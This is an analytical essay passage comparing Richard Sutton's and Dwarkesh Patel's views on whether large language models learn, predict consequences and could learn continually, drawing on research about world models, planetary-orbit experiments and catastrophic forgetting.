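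In mathematics, at least, the results of 2026 were novel and good. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

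Sutton's exception covers these results, since a proof is a clear objective and the rules are known. The results are stronger evidence against his view that learning from human text is the wrong place to start. They also make it less likely that training with reward only brings out answers the base network would have produced in a few hundred attempts, though only OpenAI could run that comparison on its own model.

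The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel changed his mind about timing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he had argued that human-level AI was not imminent if models could not soon learn on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He is predicting that the success in mathematics will spread to other fields, but Sutton's distinction is a reason to doubt that it will spread evenly. AI research produces many results that a computer can score, such as how well a new network predicts text, while running a company produces fewer, and they arrive later.

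### The bitter lesson

Sutton's second argument against starting from human text comes from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods that used more computation kept outperforming those systems.

Many LLM developers take the essay as support for what they do. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes two readings that help explain why. On the "hard" reading, scale is all one needs, and LLMs are the best example. On the "soft" reading, methods that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to methods that rely on computation, and LLMs could be the next to lose because they learn from human writing. Sutton partly accepts both readings. In August 2026 he told Sequoia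 Capital that LLMs are "both a positive example and a negative example" of the lesson. He said they allowed an enormous increase in computation, but the internet is finite and will eventually hold them back.

Sutton claims less in this argument than in the one about ground truth, and the two do not fit together well. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge does not have to be bad, but that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad", because people become attached to it. If pretraining could not supply a prior at all, he would not need to appeal to past practice.

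The standard example, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, can support either Sutton's view or Patel's. AlphaGo began with records of human games and became better at Go than any person. AlphaZero learned without human games and was better still. Sutton concludes that the human games were a handicap. Patel points out that AlphaGo was superhuman anyway, that it came first, and that AlphaZero used much more computation. He borrows the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were a necessary step between water wheels and solar panels. Patel expects the systems that eventually replace LLMs to follow Sutton's vision, but he expects LLMs to reach human-level AI first and to build those systems.

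Sutton's worry about attachment has some support. His co-founder, Khurram Javed, told Sequoia Capital that a new approach will perform worse before it performs better, and that the large companies are too committed to their products to accept that. This is a reason for somebody to work on the alternative, but it doesn't show that LLMs will stall. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and doesn't have to hold for the next 70.

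### Do animals learn by imitation?

Patel also defended pretraining by comparing it with childhood, arguing that children copy the people around them. Sutton flatly rejected this. He sees infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone supplying the correct movements, and he said that psychology recognises no basic animal learning process called imitation. He later told Sequoia Capital that a child who hears the word "Paris" learns what sound to aim for, but that nobody tells the child which muscles to move.

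Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate skills. No one person could work out how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called such learning a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction.

Research on songbirds suggests that the two kinds of learning can be hard to separate. A young white-crowned sparrow memorises an adult's song, and later practises until its own singing matches the memory. In the 1960s the biologist Masakazu Konishi deafened sparrows that had heard the song but had not yet practised it. They never sang it normally, because they could not hear their own attempts. In Sutton's terms, the remembered song could act as a source of reward, so the young bird gets its goal from the adult but has to discover through practice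 the movements that achieve it.

Pretraining differs from animal learning because text gives the network the exact tokens it should produce. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, concedes that animals watch demonstrations but that nobody operates their muscles for them. He disputes that they start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could never learn by twitching at random, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain on internet text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution".

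That is a good answer to anyone who thinks an intelligent system must learn everything from its own experience. It is weaker as a defence of learning from text, because natural selection tested every generation of zebras against the world they had to live in, whereas a pretrained network learns about the world second-hand, from what people wrote about it.

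## Does an LLM predict what will happen, and learn when it is wrong?

In the interview, Sutton claimed that LLMs can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that an LLM will give an answer when asked how a user is likely to reply. Sutton responded that this isn't a real prediction, because the LLM will not change if the user says something else. These two claims need separate tests because something can predict events without learning from its mistakes, as a printed tide table does.

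### What the training scores

When Patel suggested that next-token prediction is a prediction about what comes next, Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, which makes it an action. That is true of the tokens an LLM writes. But when an LLM works as an agent, its context also contains observations, such as users' replies and the output of programs. Pretraining text also mixes actions and observations. A web page about a software fault may show a command followed by the error message it produced, and a scientific paper describes an experiment before giving the result. Pretraining scores the network's predictions of all these tokens, so the network is trained to predict what happened as well as what people said.

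A weakness of this practice is that other people chose the actions, often for reasons the text leaves out. If doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, deaths will often follow the drug in the records, and a network that has only learned which events tend to follow which could treat the drug as a cause of death. An agent that chose who got the drug could learn that it isn't.

Sutton's description fits the later stages of training better. When developers train an LLM on example answers or with rewards, they usually adjust the probabilities of the model's own tokens and ignore the tokens that came from the environment. So the stage that gives an LLM a goal normally teaches it little directly about consequences. Sutton's agent, by contrast, learns its transition model from everything it observes. Patel said the nearest equivalent would be to train an LLM on every token it observes,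 but that researchers had told him the simplest way of doing this doesn't work very well.

### What a capable agent must know

The best general argument that LLM agents have something like a transition model is a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that if an agent is good enough at reaching varied, multi-step goals, an observer can recover a predictive model of the agent's environment from its choices alone.

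Their method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot's key opens a stiff lock on 30% of attempts, and an experimenter wants to find that number from the robot's behaviour. The experimenter offers the robot a choice of two goals for 100 attempts, either at most 20 successes or more than 20. The robot can't influence the lock, so a competent robot chooses the likelier goal, "more than 20". The experimenter then raises the threshold until the robot switches, at about 30. Similar bets for every state and action reveal all the transition probabilities.

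The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, whose probabilities never change. The agent must choose without randomness. On every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. The error in the estimate of a probability P is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

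For the lock, an observer can estimate the true probability of 0.3 to within 0.065 from an agent that is as good as possible (δ = 0) at goals with up to 101 sub-goals. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best agent, the estimate is still within 0.092. An observer may learn nothing about the probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate results.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. Both changes bring the theorem closer to covering LLMs, which normally sample their tokens from a probability distribution and see little of the computer they are working on.

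These results concern the transition model, since they are about what follows each action and not just how the agent represents the present. But Richens and colleagues point out that the results don't show that the agent uses this information to plan. Similarly, somebody could estimate the chance of rain from whether a neighbour takes an umbrella, without knowing how the neighbour decided. The theorem also applies to LLMs only as far as they meet its conditions. An agent that does well at long and varied software tasks probably contains a good deal of information about how software responds, but fluent conversation is not evidence that an LLM contains such information.

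### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict very well without learning the laws behind what it predicts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of the type used in LLMs, with 109 million weights, on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then trained it further to predict the strength of the force on each planet, which Newton's law determines from two masses and the distance between them. When they fitted formulas to its outputs on five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, all wrong. In three of them the force depended on one mass alone and not on distance.

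Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the original network's design. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. A network given the last 100 positions then learned the shape of each planet's ellipse, as Kepler had, while one given only the last two learned the forces, as in Newton's law. The network that learned ellipses predicted better, so accuracy alone would not have shown which one had learned the forces.

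Vafa and colleagues use "world model" to mean a mapping from a history to the state of the world. In Sutton's 2022 paper, perception does this mapping. The planetary data also contain no actions, so the experiment can't show whether a network has a transition model. The experiment does count against Patel's assumption that a network must build a robust world model to predict well. But it doesn't support Sutton's claim that such networks can't predict what will happen, because this network did predict what would happen.

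The same researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Their networks' preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time. But when the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had apparently learned only as much about the state as it needed to predict the next token.

### Training LLMs on consequences

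A more direct approach is to train an LLM on actions together with their results. Meta's researchers did this with a code-writing LLM of 32 billion weights, described in *CWM* (2025). They ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the variables before and after each line, treating the line as the action and the new values as the observation. They added 3 million records of a software agent at work, including its failures, and trained the network to predict both what the agent did and what the computer returned. The finished model scored 94.3% on a test of predicting the output of short programs.

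That is a transition model in Sutton's sense, though for a world with exact rules. Meta's researchers give only early examples of these predictions helping the model write code. Their reason for the project partly supports Sutton, since they believe learning what code looks like is not enough to learn what it does.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers more of what LLM agents do. The team collected over 10 million records of agents using terminals, search engines, phones and other software, and trained LLMs to predict the result of each action. After a tap on "Buy Now", for example, the model writes out the predicted checkout screen. The trained models predicted significantly better than leading general-purpose LLMs, which suggests that ordinary training leaves this ability underdeveloped. Training an agent to make these predictions first also improved its later performance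 on seven benchmarks.

But better prediction doesn't always lead to better choices. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that an agent needs the information that affects its next decision, and that most of what a program prints may be irrelevant. In the paper's method, the agent first writes down what it believes about its environment and which open questions could change its next action. Agents trained this way did better in two environments than agents trained to predict the next observation. Sutton's design has a similar advantage, because his transition model predicts the next subjective state, which can leave out irrelevant detail.

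Researchers have also begun to connect prediction with action. In *WMLLM* (2026), an LLM must predict the outcome of its proposed solution before trying it, and the error in that prediction affects the training signal. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a test in which an LLM agent has four candidate actions. A world model predicts the state after each action, and a critic estimates the chance of success from that state. The state is the text of the prompt, which includes the five most recent observations and actions. This system has a state, a policy, a transition model and a value function, so it is Sutton's planning loop built around an LLM.

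Such work casts doubt on Sutton's claim to Sequoia Capital in August 2026 that his field has "no instances" of learning a model and then planning with it. His 2022 paper cites one, DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. It did this by learning a model of what its moves would lead to and using that model to search through possible moves. Sutton admitted as he spoke that there was probably a counterexample, and Javed qualified the claim: "At least not with self-discovered abstractions."

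The claim is easier to defend with that qualification. MuZero learned its own internal description of a position, but its model advanced one move at a time. Sutton and Javed want an agent that finds larger steps for itself, such as a flight to another city, and plans with those. But nearly everything in reinforcement learning also fails that standard, as LLMs do.

### Surprise in training and in use

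Sutton's second claim is about what happens after a wrong prediction. The training penalty described earlier also measures surprise. It is 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for a token that the network gave a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 nats for one that it gave a probability of 0.01. Suppose a coding agent gives a probability of 0.99 to its tests passing and 0.01 to their failing, and they fail. Training on that output would give a penalty of 4.6 nats and adjust the weights to make "failed" more probable in similar situations. When the agent is in use, its weights stay the same. The word "failed" is only added to the context, and the agent will probably start looking for the bug.

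Sutton was therefore wrong to tell Patel that an LLM makes no changes when something unexpected happens, but right that it doesn't learn in his sense. In the common model, new text in the context changes the subjective state, while learning changes the parts that produce and use that state. Javed made the same distinction to Sequoia Capital, saying that more context changes the model's state but that the model had already learned how to respond to that context.

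Sutton thinks fixed weights can't be enough because of the big world hypothesis, which Javed has written up as a paper. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge must therefore be a rough approximation, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. Sutton's examples include the wear in a robot's motors and what the people interviewing him were thinking. He calls synthetic training data "a big mistake" because any program that generates it describes a much smaller world. When an interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to keep finding and correcting the simulator's errors. He wants agents to learn their own simulators and correct them from experience.

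Richens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theorem. If an agent can't learn an accurate model in advance, its success at long tasks isn't guaranteed, so it will have to do some of its learning while it works. Neither argument shows that the new knowledge has to go into the weights. A note in the context is enough to record that a client dislikes phone calls, but it is harder to say whether notes are enough when the agent has to learn a new way of thinking.

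### Can context do the work of learning?

Patel argues that LLMs already show something like continual learning within their context. This ability emerged without being built in, because training favored networks that could use long sequences. Patel thinks it might extend to whole jobs if information could pass from one context to the next, or if a model could start its own fine-tuning the way it now calls other tools. But he says he is "genuinely agnostic" about how well such techniques would work.

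Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that imitation cannot teach a network to learn continually. He considers a network trained to imitate a program while the program teaches itself an Atari game over a million steps. Once the network's weights are frozen, it might copy the play of a beginner or an expert. But to keep improving as the program does, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its temporary activity. Byrnes thinks no practical network could do this.

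In his other thought experiment, Byrnes removes everything related to linear algebra from an LLM's training data and then puts a linear algebra textbook in its context. He predicts that the LLM could not extend the book's ideas, because it would have to work up through them again for each new token in a fixed number of layers. To make sense of eigenvectors, for example, it would first need to understand matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices.

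Critics reply that the LLM could write itself explanations simple enough to use in the next step, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write ones that work. Byrnes answers that such notes would only be more textbook for the model to read. Nobody has run the experiment. His argument is strongest against models trained only by imitation, because training with rewards on long tasks directly pushes a model to learn from its context.

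Models with fixed weights can already complete long tasks. The evaluation organisation METR measures this by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In early 2025 the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a person a day.

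A person would have to learn a lot during a task of that length, such as how an unfamiliar program is organised. Byrnes replied to earlier results of this kind that a network that has read billions of lines of code may need to learn very little. Success at such tasks can't settle that disagreement. A better test would be a job that depends on knowledge that isn't in the training data and takes people months to acquire.

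### Changing the weights in use

An alternative is to keep training the network while it is in use, but simple ways of doing this cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old knowledge. Suppose, for example, that a network answers question A with w₁ + w₂ and question B with w₂ + w₃. Each weight is 0.5, so both answers are 1, which is correct. Then the correct answer to B changes to 2. Ordinary training raises w₂ and w₃ equally, to 1 each, which corrects B. But A also uses w₂, so its answer rises to 1.5, although the correct answer to A is still 1.

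Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable". His first remedy is to give every weight its own step size, which the network learns as it goes. If w₂ had a step size near zero, almost all of the correction to B would come from w₃, which would rise to about 1.5, and A would stay close to 1. The hard part is learning from a single stream of experience which of billions of weights should stay fixed.

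The second remedy, continual backpropagation, addresses a different problem. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that networks trained on one task after another gradually lose the ability to learn. When each task was to tell two kinds of image apart, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task. Continual backpropagation preserved the ability to learn by repeatedly replacing a few little-used units with new random ones. Sutton hopes to combine the two remedies within a couple of years, so the claim that these problems are curable is still a forecast.

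Some companies already update their models in a cruder way. Javed conceded to Sequoia Capital that two models from the coding tool Cursor, including the one that completes a programmer's code, are examples of continual learning. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and updates the model in one large batch, which avoids the damage that updating on a single example would do. Javed objects that one user can't teach the model something specific without competing with every other user.

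Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes Titans, a Google design in which a small memory module changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens, while the main network stays fixed. This is a small version of the learning that Sutton says LLMs lack. A later Google model, HOPE, has layers that learn at different speeds, and it did better than standard networks on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests did not examine whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such models are probably just forgetting "a little bit less".

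Developers also have reasons to keep weights fixed. If every conversation changed a model, malicious users could teach it to behave badly, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid.

Javed told Sequoia Capital that pretraining is fine and that the "big disagreement" is over stopping the learning afterwards. He thinks the new algorithms could let LLMs keep learning, but developers would have to train a new model from scratch, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else.
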